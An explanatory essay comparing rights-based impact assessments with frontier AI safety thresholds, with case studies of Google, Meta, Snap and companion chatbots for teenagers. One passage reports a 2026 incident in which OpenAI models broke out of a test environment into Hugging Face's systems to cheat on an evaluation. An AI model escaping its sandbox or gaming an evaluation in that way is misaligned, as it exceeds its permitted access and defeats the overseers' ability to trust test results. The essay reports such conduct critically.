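# Rights-based and risk-based assessment of frontier AI before deployment

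## What a rights assessment and a risk threshold each ask

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build such models. Before each one reaches the public, its developer has to make a release decision, which covers whether to release the model at all, when, to whom (a few partners, paying customers or the general public), and with which tools and safeguards.

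Two methods have developed separately for assessing an AI system's possible effects on people before its release. AI companies mainly use frontier safety policies, which are their published rules for testing models for severe dangers and for the safeguards each level of danger requires. The older method is the human rights impact assessment (HRIA), a study of how a product or activity may affect people's internationally recognised rights and what to do about it. A child rights impact assessment (CRIA) is the same kind of study based on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Teams using the two methods can find different problems in the same chatbot.

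### Starting from the person

A right is a claim that a person holds against someone who has a duty to honour it. A patient's right to privacy, for instance, is a claim against the hospital that keeps their records. International human rights treaties place the duty mainly on states. Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), companies should also avoid infringing people's rights and deal with any harm they are involved in. The principles create no new legal duties, so whether a court can act against a company that ignores them depends largely on national law.

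A company that follows the standard looks for possible harm before it begins a new activity and again before major decisions, such as a product launch. It consults rights-holders, meaning anyone whose rights the activity may affect, whether or not they use the product. Where that is impossible, it consults independent experts and human rights defenders. It then acts on its findings, checks whether the action worked and reports on it. If it has caused or contributed to harm, it helps to provide a remedy, which can mean an apology, compensation or restoring people to their previous situation. A company may include all this in its ordinary risk management, provided that it considers risks to rights-holders and not just to itself.

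BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025) sets out a procedure for assessing generative AI, drawn up by a consultancy that has assessed products for several technology companies. Assessors define the scope, win the cooperation of the teams concerned, gather evidence, interview staff and outsiders, identify the harms, rank them and propose action. The distinctive step is identifying harms, in which assessors go through the whole list of internationally recognised rights, from life and privacy to education and cultural life, and ask how the product could affect each one. This is slow, but BSR argues that assessors who start from a ready-made catalogue of AI risks are more likely to miss things, because their own country or profession has shaped what they look for.

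No company can fix everything at once, so assessors rank harms by severity. The United Nations judges severity by three criteria, which the UN human rights office's *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2011) explains. Scale is how grave the harm is. Scope is how many people it reaches, now or later. Irremediability is any limit on restoring those people to a situation equivalent to the one they were in before. A harm can be severe by one criterion alone, so a grave injury to a single person may qualify.

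Likelihood comes second. The UN human rights office calls severity "the predominant factor" and allows probability to help settle the order of work in some circumstances. BSR gives likelihood rather more room, adding it to severity to get what it calls salience. (Whether anyone may weigh a right like a risk at all is a separate dispute, which the EU AI Act has made a practical one.)

A company cannot offset harm to one person's rights with benefits to other people, even if its product has millions of users. The UN human rights office rejects any equivalent of a carbon offset for human rights. Small harms also add up when a product reaches that many people. BSR gives the example of an image generator that reproduces a gender stereotype. One picture does little damage, but repeating the stereotype to a large audience for years may contribute to violence against women.

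### Starting from the model

A frontier safety policy starts instead from what the model can do. It lists a few dangers and sets a capability threshold for each in advance, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research itself. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI may then release the model only with safeguards that it judges sufficient. A group of OpenAI leaders from across the company recommends the safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

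Everything depends on how a danger gets onto the list. By severe harm OpenAI means "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A danger that could do this much must also pass four other tests before OpenAI tracks it at every covered release:

- It is plausible: someone can identify a causal route from frontier AI to the harm.
- It is measurable: tests can follow the ability that makes the harm possible.
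- It is net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with existing tools and without frontier AI.
- It is instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the damage at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

None of these tests sets a minimum probability. A route to the harm must exist, but it can be very unlikely. OpenAI considers likelihood later, when it judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Under the UN criteria, a rights assessor can call a harm severe on any one of three grounds, whereas OpenAI requires a danger to meet all five of its conditions, including a death toll in the thousands.

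The definition dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would develop the framework further. It still used the framework in September to rate its Astra model in *Path to Astra*.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose that a chatbot has 10 million users and seriously harms 1 in 100,000 of them each year, or 100 people, say by persuading people in a medical emergency to stay at home. Suppose also that the model behind the chatbot could help someone carry out a biological attack that would kill 10,000 people, and that the chance of such an attack is 1 in 10,000 in any year. Multiplying the chance by the death toll gives one expected death a year.

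Nobody would ever observe that one expected death, because over a decade there is a 99.9% chance that no attack happens and a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe. The bad emergency advice harms about 1,000 people over the same decade.

| | Bad emergency advice | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a given year | Close to certain | 1 in 10,000 |
| People harmed if it happens | About 100, one at a time | 10,000, in one event |
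| Expected toll per year | 100 people seriously harmed | 1 death |
| Possible remedy | Partial, for some | None for the dead |
| Severe harm as OpenAI defines it | No | Yes |

A rights assessor would put the emergency advice near the top of the list because the injuries are grave and some are permanent. People are already being injured, so the company must provide the victims with a remedy as well as fix the product. The assessor would give the company no credit for the other 9,999,900 users who came to no harm or even got useful advice.

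The assessor does not have to rank the attack last, though. It is the more severe of the two harms by the UN criteria, and dismissing it as improbable would contradict a method that puts severity before likelihood. The practical difficulty is that interviews with users and civil society groups will not reveal whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. BSR accepts that rights assessments do not replace technical tests and that a probability may be impossible to calculate. It adds that a method built around individuals may be weak at assessing society-wide effects.

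Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would track only the attack. Ten thousand deaths meet the severity condition, and the attack meets the other four if the model gives measurable help that nobody could get elsewhere. A hundred injuries a year fall far short of the severity condition. Even a chatbot that injured 5,000 people a year, one at a time, might not qualify, because the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable and the company could correct the product as reports came in.

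Lowering the threshold makes no difference here. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, covers risks that include more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. If a hundred people each stay at home on a different day, those are a hundred separate incidents. OpenAI says other parts of its safety work deal with smaller harms, but these harms do not trigger the thresholds that can hold back a release.

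On expected numbers alone this looks perverse, since the comparison is between 100 people seriously harmed and one death. Serious harm and death are not quite the same unit, but the gap is wide. The case for thresholds rests on effects that the average leaves out. Ten thousand deaths in one event can overwhelm hospitals and governments, while the same deaths spread over a century would not, and the toll could be higher still. In the worst biological scenario that OpenAI describes, millions die and society has few defences.

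The harm from such an attack also can't be undone. The company can learn from the first dozen complaints about the emergency advice, find the fault and prevent further harm, but the first report of an attack would come only after the catastrophe. This is why OpenAI wants safeguards in some cases against harms that have never occurred. The estimate for the attack is harder to check, too. Complaints and hospital records could confirm a rate of 1 in 100,000 for the emergency advice within a year or so, but no comparable evidence could confirm the chance of the attack. If that chance is really 1 in 100, the expected toll rises from one death a year to 100.

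These are good reasons to track the attack, but they don't justify leaving the emergency advice out of the release decision. A company can also set a threshold for common harms, such as a rate of serious injury above which it will not release a chatbot.

In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) make the more basic objection that much of the debate treats risk as a property of the model, when people have chosen what to name and measure. They argue that this habit sidelines rights, accountability and remedy. One of their examples is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on an evaluation. Journalists wrote about rogue AI. Independent investigators described several human decisions that had contributed to the incident, but they had excluded governance from their scope.

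The criticism is valid against the definition of severe harm, because someone at OpenAI chose the figure of "thousands". It is weaker against testing what a model can do. Most of the 10,000 people in the hypothetical attack would never have used the chatbot, and their right to life depends on someone having run the test.

### Three questions for any assessment

Rights assessments and risk thresholds can be compared by asking the same three questions of each, because judging either by the other's standards settles little. The questions also apply to laws and lawsuits.

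A rights assessment should identify the harms a company's product may cause. The United Nations wants it to describe "specific impacts on specific people", so general remarks that the product may affect privacy or equality are not enough. A finding is most valuable when the company did not already know of the harm, or knew and had not admitted it.

Standing is the entitlement to bring a challenge that a court, regulator or company must consider, and a person may have it before one of these and not the others. Consultation is weaker, because a company can interview a parents' group and then ignore its advice. The United Nations goes somewhat further than consultation, expecting companies to run complaints procedures that are open directly to the people they may harm. People should be able to use these procedures without first alleging a human rights abuse, and still be able to go to court.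 However, the company typically runs the procedure itself. OpenAI draws on academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government for its risk assessments where appropriate, but giving this advice doesn't entitle them to an answer.

Did the design or the release change because of the assessment? A design change is a change in what a system does, who can use it or when it is released. The outcome can fall on any of four steps:

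1. A document only. The company writes up the assessment and releases the product as planned.
2. Safeguards added. The same product goes to the same people, with filters, warnings or monitoring around it.
3. Features or access changed. The company removes or rebuilds a function, or closes it to some users, such as children.
4. Release delayed or cancelled.

For the hypothetical chatbot, a report on emergency advice would be step 1, a banner with the ambulance number step 2, switching off medical advice step 3, and holding the launch until the chatbot passes a test on emergencies step 4. A filter is sometimes hard to place because it also changes what the system does, but it belongs on step 2 as long as the product keeps its main functions and its users. The scale measures how far the assessment changed the decision, not how much good it did, so a well-made filter may save more people than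 a two-week delay despite ranking lower.

An assessment caused a change only if the change would not have happened anyway. A company may postpone a launch because it is short of computing power, a newspaper has run a story, or a plaintiff has threatened to sue, and later credit its assessment. The most convincing evidence is a dated finding, followed by a decision that refers to it and then a change that rivals without such an assessment did not make. A company's own later account is much weaker evidence.

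The test can also undervalue good assessments. The United Nations wants companies to start assessing as early as possible in the development of a new activity, and an early warning can lead a company to drop a bad feature before anyone outside has heard of it. Unless the company publishes what it dropped, the assessment will seem to outsiders to have produced only a document.

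## Human rights assessments at Google and Meta

Technology companies do not publish most of their human rights impact assessments. BSR, in *Human Rights Assessments in the Decisive Decade*, says that most of those it has done in the sector are unpublished. The exceptions include assessments of a Google product that was still in development, a plan that Meta had already announced, and, after the violence in Myanmar, Facebook's role there.

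### A face recognition tool for film studios

In 2019 Google was developing a tool that finds celebrities in video by comparing faces on screen with a database of licensed photographs. Media companies wanted it to search their archives and reuse old footage. The same technique could pick out a government's critics in a crowd, and Google hired BSR to assess the risks before launch.

A human rights impact assessment begins by setting its scope. BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) covered only one tool, sold to one industry. (An API lets other companies' software use the tool.) The assessors left out data on how well the tool performed, which was reviewed separately, but warned that such products may recognise people of some races more accurately than others.

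The next step is to work out whose rights are at stake. Google's customers would be companies, so the people at risk were the ones on screen. The assessors noted that "celebrity" has no agreed definition and that a loose one could put children in the database. An actor might have agreed to appear in a film without agreeing to face recognition, and several firms might hold different parts of the consent records. Famous people also attract more harassment, and labelled images could help someone fabricate misleading content about them. Once governments learned what broadcasters could do, they might demand that footage of politically active performers be removed, or that data on where a star had been be handed over. The rights affected included privacy, children's rights, personal security, non-discrimination and freedom of expression.

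In the published summary, BSR says its method includes consulting independent experts and people who may be affected, but it names none of them and doesn't say how many it consulted, so readers can't tell whether the assessors spoke to any actors.

The ranking of harms left clearer traces. The assessors judged mainstream film less risky than news, footage from ordinary users or recordings from security cameras, which more often involve vulnerable people. That distinction reappears in the limits that Google said it intended to set:

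- Customers had to work in entertainment, media or sport, declare a permitted use and get approval through a process that a team from several parts of Google would oversee.
- They could use the tool only on professionally filmed material that they owned or had adequate consent to use.
- The database would include only people whose main profession involves voluntarily being the subject of media attention.
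- Celebrities could ask Google to remove them.

Customers also could not add names to the tool, 9to5Google reported at the launch, so they could not use it as a general face search.

These limits belong on step 3 of the outcome scale because they closed the product to most potential buyers and kept most faces out of it. BSR's influence on them is less clear. Google Cloud announced that BSR's input "played an essential role in shaping" the tool's capabilities and policies, but that is the company's own account. Google had also said in December 2018, before the assessment appeared, that it would not sell general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through the policy questions. On the other hand, Amazon had offered celebrity recognition since 2017 without restricting it to media companies. Most likely Google was already cautious and BSR helped turn that caution into specific rules.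 BSR could do this because Google commissioned the work while the tool was still in development, a point Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee stress in *Google's Human Rights by Design*.

Follow-up was the weak point, because Google sees little of what customers do with the tool and can't easily tell whether they keep to the terms. BSR recommended that Google talk regularly with customers about how they use the tool and how it might be misused. It also warned that a buyer Google turned away might go to a less careful supplier.

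### Encrypting private messages

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company carrying the message can't read it and has no text to give the police unless a user reports the conversation. WhatsApp already worked this way when Facebook, now Meta, announced in March 2019 that it would extend encryption to Messenger and Instagram.

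Meta commissioned an assessment seven months later. One stated aim of BSR's *Meta's Expansion of End-to-End Encryption* (2022) was to help ensure that Meta implemented encryption in line with human rights. That aim largely takes the decision to encrypt as given. The assessors worked from October 2019 to September 2021, while Meta was still making design decisions, and warned that they had not reviewed the finished system. The assessment excluded WhatsApp's existing encryption and most of a separate plan to let people send messages between Meta services.

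The rights-holders were Meta's 2.8 billion users and an unknown number of other people, such as a child whose abuser shares pictures of the abuse. To find those most at risk, the assessors look for people who face legal or social discrimination, people with practical disadvantages such as poverty, and people who have to stay hidden, such as undocumented migrants. These groups may suffer most from encrypted messaging and also gain most from it. Encryption can protect a dissident from state surveillance, but it can also hide a trafficker's messages from people who could help a trafficked teenager.

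BSR could not interview a representative sample of 2.8 billion people, so it interviewed academics and organisations that work on privacy, free expression, child protection, violence against women, trafficking and terrorism, and had outsiders review a draft. Meta (2022) reports dozens of interviewees in its published response. The UN principles allow this substitute, but it meant that adults spoke for children. BSR suggested that future assessments might benefit from talking to rights-holders directly.

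Ranking by severity is central to the method on paper, but it helped surprisingly little. With so many users, almost every harm reaches a very large number of people, and its gravity and the chance of remedying it vary from case to case. Likelihood didn't separate the risks either, because the assessors thought nearly all of them highly likely and found many already occurring on WhatsApp. The main ones were child sexual abuse, viral hate speech and falsehoods, covert influence campaigns, illegal sales, trafficking and terrorism. The severity criteria offer no obvious way to rank these risks, and a company assessing a very popular chatbot would have the same difficulty.

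How the assessors settled conflicts between rights mattered more. Meta scanned every picture and video in its unencrypted messages for known images of child sexual abuse, and encryption would end that. One proposed substitute is client-side scanning, in which software on the user's device checks for such images and reports a match. BSR tests such proposals through what it calls counterbalancing, which requires any limit on a right to have a legitimate aim, be necessary and proportionate, and not discriminate. Finding abuse images is plainly a legitimate aim, but BSR concluded that scanning with existing technology would undermine the encryption and disproportionately restrict privacy and other rights. Critics also feared that governments would force companies to scan for political material. BSR therefore advised Meta not to deploy client-side scanning yet, but to keep researching methods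 that might avoid these problems.

The assessors also had to judge how closely Meta was connected to the harm, because this determines what it owes the victims. A company that causes or contributes to harm is expected to provide a remedy, while one that is only linked to it through a user or business partner need only use its influence to reduce the harm. BSR concluded that the plan itself would not cause or contribute to harm, as long as Meta took reasonable precautions. It reasoned that the benefits come directly from the encryption, while the harms tend to come from people who break the law and Meta's rules.

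This is the most debatable part of the assessment. Meta was choosing to switch off a detection system that worked, and it could foresee that some abusers would benefit. Whether that counts as contributing to the abuse depends on how well the replacement safeguards work, which nobody could measure before Meta built them.

### What Meta did with the advice

BSR made 45 recommendations, and Meta answered each one in public.

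| Meta's answer | Number | Example of a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing | 34 | Make it easier to report abusive messages |
| Implementing in part | 4 | Have outside organisations, as well as staff, audit the moderation software |
| Assessing feasibility | 6 | Publish figures on detected abuse by gender, region or age |
| No further action | 1 | Keep researching client-side scanning for child abuse images |

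The total of 34 overstates BSR's influence because Meta counts a recommendation as "implementing" if it was already doing something consistent with it. For example, when BSR advised it to measure whether user reports keep people safe, Meta replied that it continuously assessed its tools and would go on doing so. Meta also disagreed with BSR on more than the one recommendation it refused. It rejected outside audits, calling them neither appropriate nor effective, but filed that answer under "in part" because it would carry out internal audits.

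By April 2022 Meta had cut the number of steps needed to report a message, made the reporting option more prominent and let users mark a report as involving a child. Most of these changes are safeguards, which are step 2 on the outcome scale. Reports had risen by almost 50% in a year, which could mean that reporting had become easier or that abuse had grown. Meta described BSR's proposed safeguards as broadly consistent with an approach it had announced in December 2021. BSR had finished its main work shortly before that announcement, so its advice may have shaped the approach or merely matched it.

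Later progress is harder to judge from outside because the updates come from the company itself. Meta (2024) reports follow-up on four assessments, including the one on encryption. Meta began encrypting personal chats on Messenger by default in December 2023, but on Instagram encryption remained optional, off by default and unavailable in many places. Wicho's *Instagram se baja los pantalones y eliminará el cifrado* (2026) reported in March that Instagram would remove the option on 8 May, officially because few people used it. AgenciaFe's *Instagram ya no tiene el cifrado de extremo a extremo* (2026) confirmed in June that Instagram had removed it.

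Lovejoy (2026), in *Instagram encryption U-turn leaves us all more vulnerable*, criticised the reversal, noting that Meta had cited technical difficulties for years. A child protection group might well welcome the change, because Meta can again scan Instagram messages for abuse images. Meta abandoned half of the plan that BSR had spent two years assessing, and neither the assessors nor the people they had interviewed could require Meta to explain the decision.

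### Facebook in Myanmar

From August 2017, Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Hatred of the Rohingya had been spreading on Facebook for years. In November 2018, Facebook published BSR's assessment of its role and accepted that it had not done enough to stop people from using its service to incite violence.

BSR's assessors used much the same method as they later used for Google, but in Myanmar they could meet rights-holders in person. They visited the country twice and consulted about 60 affected people and other stakeholders. Assessors can describe harm far more precisely once it has happened, because they know who the victims are and what people posted. By then, however, a company can only repair and reform, whereas the limits on Google's tool were ready before the first customer signed up. Among other things, BSR recommended a company-wide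 human rights policy, which Facebook adopted in 2021. In December 2021 several Rohingya refugees sued the company over its alleged part in the genocide (JURIST, *Facebook parent company Meta releases first annual human rights report*, 2022).

### What an assessment of generative AI adds to thresholds

BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) is much broader than these product studies. It covers everyone involved in generative AI, including the suppliers of training data, the developers of models and apps, and the organisations and individuals who use them. The assessors interviewed people across the industry and drew on their own unpublished assessments of AI products from the previous two years.

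Many of the harms they describe fall outside the three areas that OpenAI tracks. A chatbot may reveal bank details from its training data. Someone may use an image generator to put real children's faces on nude bodies. A virtual companion that a mental health patient relies on may nudge the patient to buy medicines. Call centres may hire fewer people, and the workers who label training data may see distressing material for low pay. None of these would count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition.

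For most of these harms, BSR also describes how each party could contribute. With the images of children, the data supplier may fail to remove abuse material, the model's developer may not test for determined misuse, the app's developer may leave out a filter, and the company that runs the app may offer no way to report its output. A threshold policy applies to one company's models, so it would cover only part of this chain.

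BSR says much less about weapons and loss of control. In its background chapter, it lists the acquisition of weapons and self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself) among dangerous capabilities, and mentions that a model might gather power and resources or act without human command. In the part on bodily integrity, which includes the right to life, the assessors analyse incitement to violence, attacks on individuals, and failures of critical systems, such as a power cut or the accidental discharge of a weapon. This part does not cover a novice using a model to make a pathogen. Cyberattacks appear mainly as a threat to property, through scams and stolen data, which looks dated after OpenAI's August 2026 announcement about "an era of cyber-critical capabilities".

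Human rights law doesn't require this emphasis, since a pandemic would violate the right to life on an enormous scale. The emphasis may stem partly from BSR's view that developers can't, and perhaps shouldn't, deal with every risk in the model itself, because content that is harmful in one setting may be useful in another. This is right about hate speech, which a moderation tool has to recognise, but much less convincing for instructions for making a pathogen, which are dangerous in almost any app.

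### Two hundred companies

In *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, the World Benchmarking Alliance reported in January 2026 that, of 200 large technology companies, 77 had published principles for ethical AI and 24 had explained how they govern AI internally. None had shown proof of a comprehensive human rights impact assessment of the AI systems it developed, bought or used. Microsoft came closest, by commissioning an assessment of technology it licenses to law enforcement agencies.

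The finding is based on what companies can show, and they may do more than that. Some told the Alliance that they carried out proper HRIAs, but they rarely disclosed the results or which groups or AI functions were covered. By then, BSR had completed several assessments of generative AI products, but its clients never published the assessments. Google's 2019 summary would probably not have met the standard either, because it is four pages long, covers only one tool and does not name anyone the assessors consulted.

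OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish a system card or model card with their major models. It typically describes how the company tested the model, what risks it found and which safeguards it added. A system card may well report tests for bias or bad medical advice, which a human rights impact assessment could use as evidence. But a company can publish a card without going through the list of rights, consulting the people affected or saying what remedy it owes them. BSR recommends such documents as a supplement to human rights assessment, not a replacement for it. One or more of the three companies may have a full assessment on file, but outsiders can't use an unpublished assessment to judge a release decision.

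### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Critics object that the company under assessment pays the assessor. Google funded the study of its celebrity tool, although BSR kept editorial control. Techdirt's *Social Responsibility Organization Says Meta's Embrace Of Encryption Is Important* defends the Meta study by arguing that BSR would not sacrifice its reputation for a fee. Reputation does restrain an assessor, but BSR's clients are companies, and its members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, so it could lose as much work by being known for harsh findings as by being known for lenient ones.

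The recommendations that Meta rejected are better evidence of BSR's independence. Still, BSR told neither Google nor Meta to abandon its plan. BSR's conclusions can also be worth money to a client. BSR explains that a company with adequate safeguards is more likely to be merely linked to a harm, and so to have no duty to provide a remedy. The assessor, whom the company pays, gives an opinion on whether the safeguards are adequate, and the company can quote that opinion, although it doesn't bind a court.

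The company also chooses what to assess. Ranking Digital Rights, which scores technology companies on their policies, credits Meta for publishing shortened assessments of several countries and for its work on encryption, but says Meta has been less open about issues fundamental to how it operates. Google's assessment was practical largely because it dealt with one tool, but a company could commission many such narrow studies without ever examining its main business.

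A company can also withhold the results of an assessment. In 2022 Meta published only a summary of the law firm Foley Hoag's assessment of its effects in India, although Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch had demanded the full text, as Dawn reported. Meta did publish the encryption study in full, and called this "exceptional". Confidentiality can make employees franker with an assessor, and some details would help people get round the safeguards, but neither reason justifies letting the company write the only public account of its failings.

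Finally, the company doesn't have to act on any of the findings. Defenders can reply that assessors who join a project early don't need formal powers, because they can persuade engineers before the design is fixed. Google's tool supports this argument, but persuasion works only if the company is willing to listen. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct to allow more discussion of immigration and gender, and said it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Meta (2026) lists both changes as ways of reducing the risk that its moderation limits free expression. Rights groups discussed the effects with Meta in 2025, but they had no veto. The episode also shows how easily a company can cite one right to support a decision that puts other rights at risk. Meta still bases its priorities on a company-wide assessment from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

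### Where a person can complain

The people BSR interviewed had no standing to demand an answer from Google or Meta. Company complaint channels offer a little more. Meta's users can appeal most decisions on their posts and accounts. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up, also gives binding rulings on the cases it accepts and non-binding advice on policy. These channels help someone whose post Meta has removed, but they give nobody a right to challenge a new product. When BSR suggested asking the Board what content rules should apply to private messages, Meta agreed only to assess whether that was feasible.

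Google's opt-out is a small but useful entitlement because celebrities can ask to be removed from the database without first proving harm. If the tool was misused, though, BSR expected them to complain to the media company that had used it, not to Google. Generative AI makes it even harder to know where to complain, because the victim of a fake nude may not know which app produced it or whose model the app runs on. BSR therefore proposes that when several companies must act together, a single point of contact should coordinate the remedy, so that the companies can't keep passing the victim to one another.

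Outside the companies, a person can complain to an OECD national contact point. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has guidelines for multinational companies that include a chapter on human rights in line with the UN Guiding Principles. About 50 governments have adopted the guidelines, and each must maintain a contact point. Victims, unions and campaign groups can all file complaints. The contact point decides whether a complaint deserves further examination, offers mediation if it does, and publishes a statement at the end. This gives complainants weak standing before a government body, because the contact point can't force a company to take part, and it can't award compensation or stop a product.

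Rohingya youth groups have filed such a complaint against Meta, and Amnesty International reported in 2022 that the US contact point was considering it. A complaint may also concern harm that has not happened yet, so in principle someone could file one before an AI model is released. But cases often take a year or more, and by then the developer will usually have replaced the model.

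## Chatbots and teenagers

When BSR assessed Meta's encryption plan, adults spoke for children, who had as much at stake as anyone. A child rights impact assessment (CRIA) should prevent this. It is based on a 1989 UN convention that protects everyone under 18. The United States, whose companies make many of the most popular chatbots, is the only UN member state that has not ratified the convention.

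### What a CRIA adds

General human rights assessments can cover children, but often in little depth. The BSR study *Child Rights Impact Assessments in Relation to the Digital Environment* (Erwin-Rose, Darnton and Ogunleye, 2025) graded 14 published assessments on their coverage of children. Three did not mention children, and three mentioned them only in passing. Only two considered how effects differ between younger and older children.

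Under Article 3 of the convention, a child's best interests are a primary consideration in decisions about children. A company may also consider revenue, but it should be able to explain how a feature serves the children who will use it. That can be awkward because, as people interviewed by BSR noted, companies have an incentive to keep teenagers online longer, even when that means less sleep.

Article 12 gives children who can form their own views the right to express them on matters that affect them. Adults must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity, but the child has no veto.

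Article 6 covers development as well as survival, so an assessor has to consider how a product may affect the way a child develops. A filter for forbidden content can't detect those effects. For example, a chatbot friend that always agrees might make it harder for a 13-year-old to learn how to handle an argument, even if every message complied with the company's rules.

Under the convention's principle of evolving capacities, parents' guidance should give way to the child's own judgement as the child matures. A rule that suits a 13-year-old may be far too strict for a 17-year-old. Younger children also understand less about the software. Many may not realise that an algorithm can suggest a "friend" to them, according to the Council of Europe's *Feasibility, timeliness and pertinence of elaborating a Child rights impact assessment tool* (2024), a note prepared by the charity 5Rights Foundation.

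The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects children from abuse and exploitation, but it also gives them rights to information, expression, play and privacy, and these aims can conflict. A company can protect teenagers from a chatbot by barring them from using it, but this may isolate a gay teenager who has nobody at home to talk to. Letting parents read the conversations would compromise that teenager's privacy.

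### A companion chatbot, step by step

In 2025 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, published the D-CRIA Toolbox, a set of materials for such assessments. Its core is a spreadsheet that produces outputs automatically once assessors fill it in, according to UNICEF's *Assessing child rights impacts in relation to the digital environment*. It comes with instructions, a quick-start guide, answers to common questions, slides for persuading colleagues and advice on consulting children. UNICEF intends it for companies that develop or use any digital technology, including AI. The Council of Europe note had predicted that the toolbox would not deal with AI specifically, so assessors may have to supply most of the knowledge about chatbots themselves.

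BSR helped UNICEF develop the toolbox, and its study found seven steps that almost all CRIA methods share. Suppose a company wants to apply them to a companion chatbot, an app where users have long conversations with a character that remembers them and acts as a friend or partner. The company expects 2 million users aged 13 to 17. This app is invented, and the findings below are illustrative.

1. Define the scope. The assessors look at the character, its memory and the notifications that call users back, as well as the language model underneath. They include children under 13 who will lie about their age. Some companies told BSR that they had no such users because their rules forbid them.
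2. Gather data. The assessors find out how long teenagers talk to similar apps, at what hours and about what. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations in a given week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, 3,000 of the app's teenagers would do so every week, although the true rate for a companion app could be much higher or lower.
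3. Consult people. The assessors talk to teenagers of different ages, and to psychologists, teachers and crisis counsellors. UNICEF's *Spotlight guidance on best practices for stakeholder engagement with children in D-CRIAs* also covers situations in which a company should not approach children directly. Teenagers in a current crisis would be an obvious example, and the assessors could learn from clinicians instead.
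4. Assess the effects on every right in the convention. One finding might be that a 14-year-old who mentions suicidal thoughts at night gets sympathy and agreement but no route to a human being. Others might concern stored confessions, sexual role play and charges for continuing a conversation. The assessors also record benefits, such as practice in talking for a very shy child. They then rank the harms by severity.
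5. Choose the response. The order of preference is to avoid a harm, then reduce it, then restore what the child has lost, and finally provide another remedy.
6. Communicate the findings, including in a form that children can understand.
7. Keep checking. A new version of the model can change how the character behaves overnight, so the assessment needs repeating. Companies told BSR that they did not plan to do this regularly unless the business or product changed significantly.

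UNICEF's *Guidance for Assessors* supplies sample recommendations for the fifth step, which is where the conflicts between rights become practical. For the invented app, four options might look like this:

| Measure | What it could prevent | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove romantic characters and messages that urge users to return | Sexual content and some dependence | Older teenagers' freedom to write romantic fiction |
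| Interrupt a crisis conversation and offer a helpline | Harmful replies at the worst moment | Trust, if the teenager feels cut off |
| Alert a parent | Delay in getting help | Privacy, and safety if the parent is the problem |
| Close the app to under-18s | Most harm to teenagers on this app | Any benefits, plus age checks for adults |

An assessor could reasonably tell a company to keep teenagers from using a chatbot character until it handles crisis conversations reliably, because a child's death cannot be undone. Alerting parents every time a 17-year-old sounds sad would be much harder to justify.

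### Few companies do this

BSR found only four public child rights impact assessments (CRIAs) by companies of technology products or services, one of them published in full. It also read four confidential ones from its own files. Consultants conducted seven of the eight, and seven dated from the previous four years. Telecommunications companies did more of these assessments than the rest of the industry. *Impact and Risk Assessments*, from UNICEF's research office Innocenti, names two such companies, Verizon and Millicom.

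Most companies that BSR interviewed considered risks to children, but only as a safety issue. They counted user reports, rule violations and deleted posts, and concentrated on sexual abuse, privacy, extortion and bullying. Few went through the full list of rights. Some said that publishing a list of risks, or of recommendations they could not carry out, might expose them to lawsuits. BSR sells rights-based assessments, so it has an interest in finding that companies do too few, but its count is very small and easy to check.

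UNICEF's *Corporate reporting on child rights in the digital environment* (2025) reviewed 195 reports from 95 companies and found meaningful information on children's rights in 27% of them. This information was mostly about images of sexual abuse, and AI companies disclosed almost nothing about children's rights.

Snap, Character.AI and OpenAI had not published any CRIAs of their chatbots when the events below took place. Each company still made changes for teenagers, and the timing of those changes helps explain why.

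| | Snap's My AI | Character.AI | OpenAI's ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm or warning | March 2023: unsafe advice to testers posing as teenagers | November 2023 and February 2024: deaths of users aged 13 and 14 | April 2025: death of a user aged 16 |
| Assessment | Data protection assessment before launch, revised by November 2023 | None published | Safety tests in system cards |
| Complaint | October 2023: regulator's preliminary notice | October 2024: first lawsuit over a death | August 2025: lawsuit |
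| Main change | January 2024: parents can switch it off | November 2025: no open-ended chat for under-18s | September 2025: parental controls; January 2026: age prediction |

### Snap rewrites its assessment

Snap runs Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers. In February 2023 it gave paying subscribers a chatbot called My AI, which used OpenAI's technology, and in April it extended the chatbot to all users. My AI sat at the top of each user's chat list, and at first only subscribers could remove it.

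The first public evidence of harm came from adults pretending to be children. In March a Washington Post columnist told Snap's chatbot, My AI, that he was 15 and planning a party, and it advised him on hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis. In April Snap said the chatbot would take a user's registered age into account and parents would be able to see whether their teenagers were using it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), didn't open its investigation until June, so it can't have caused these changes.

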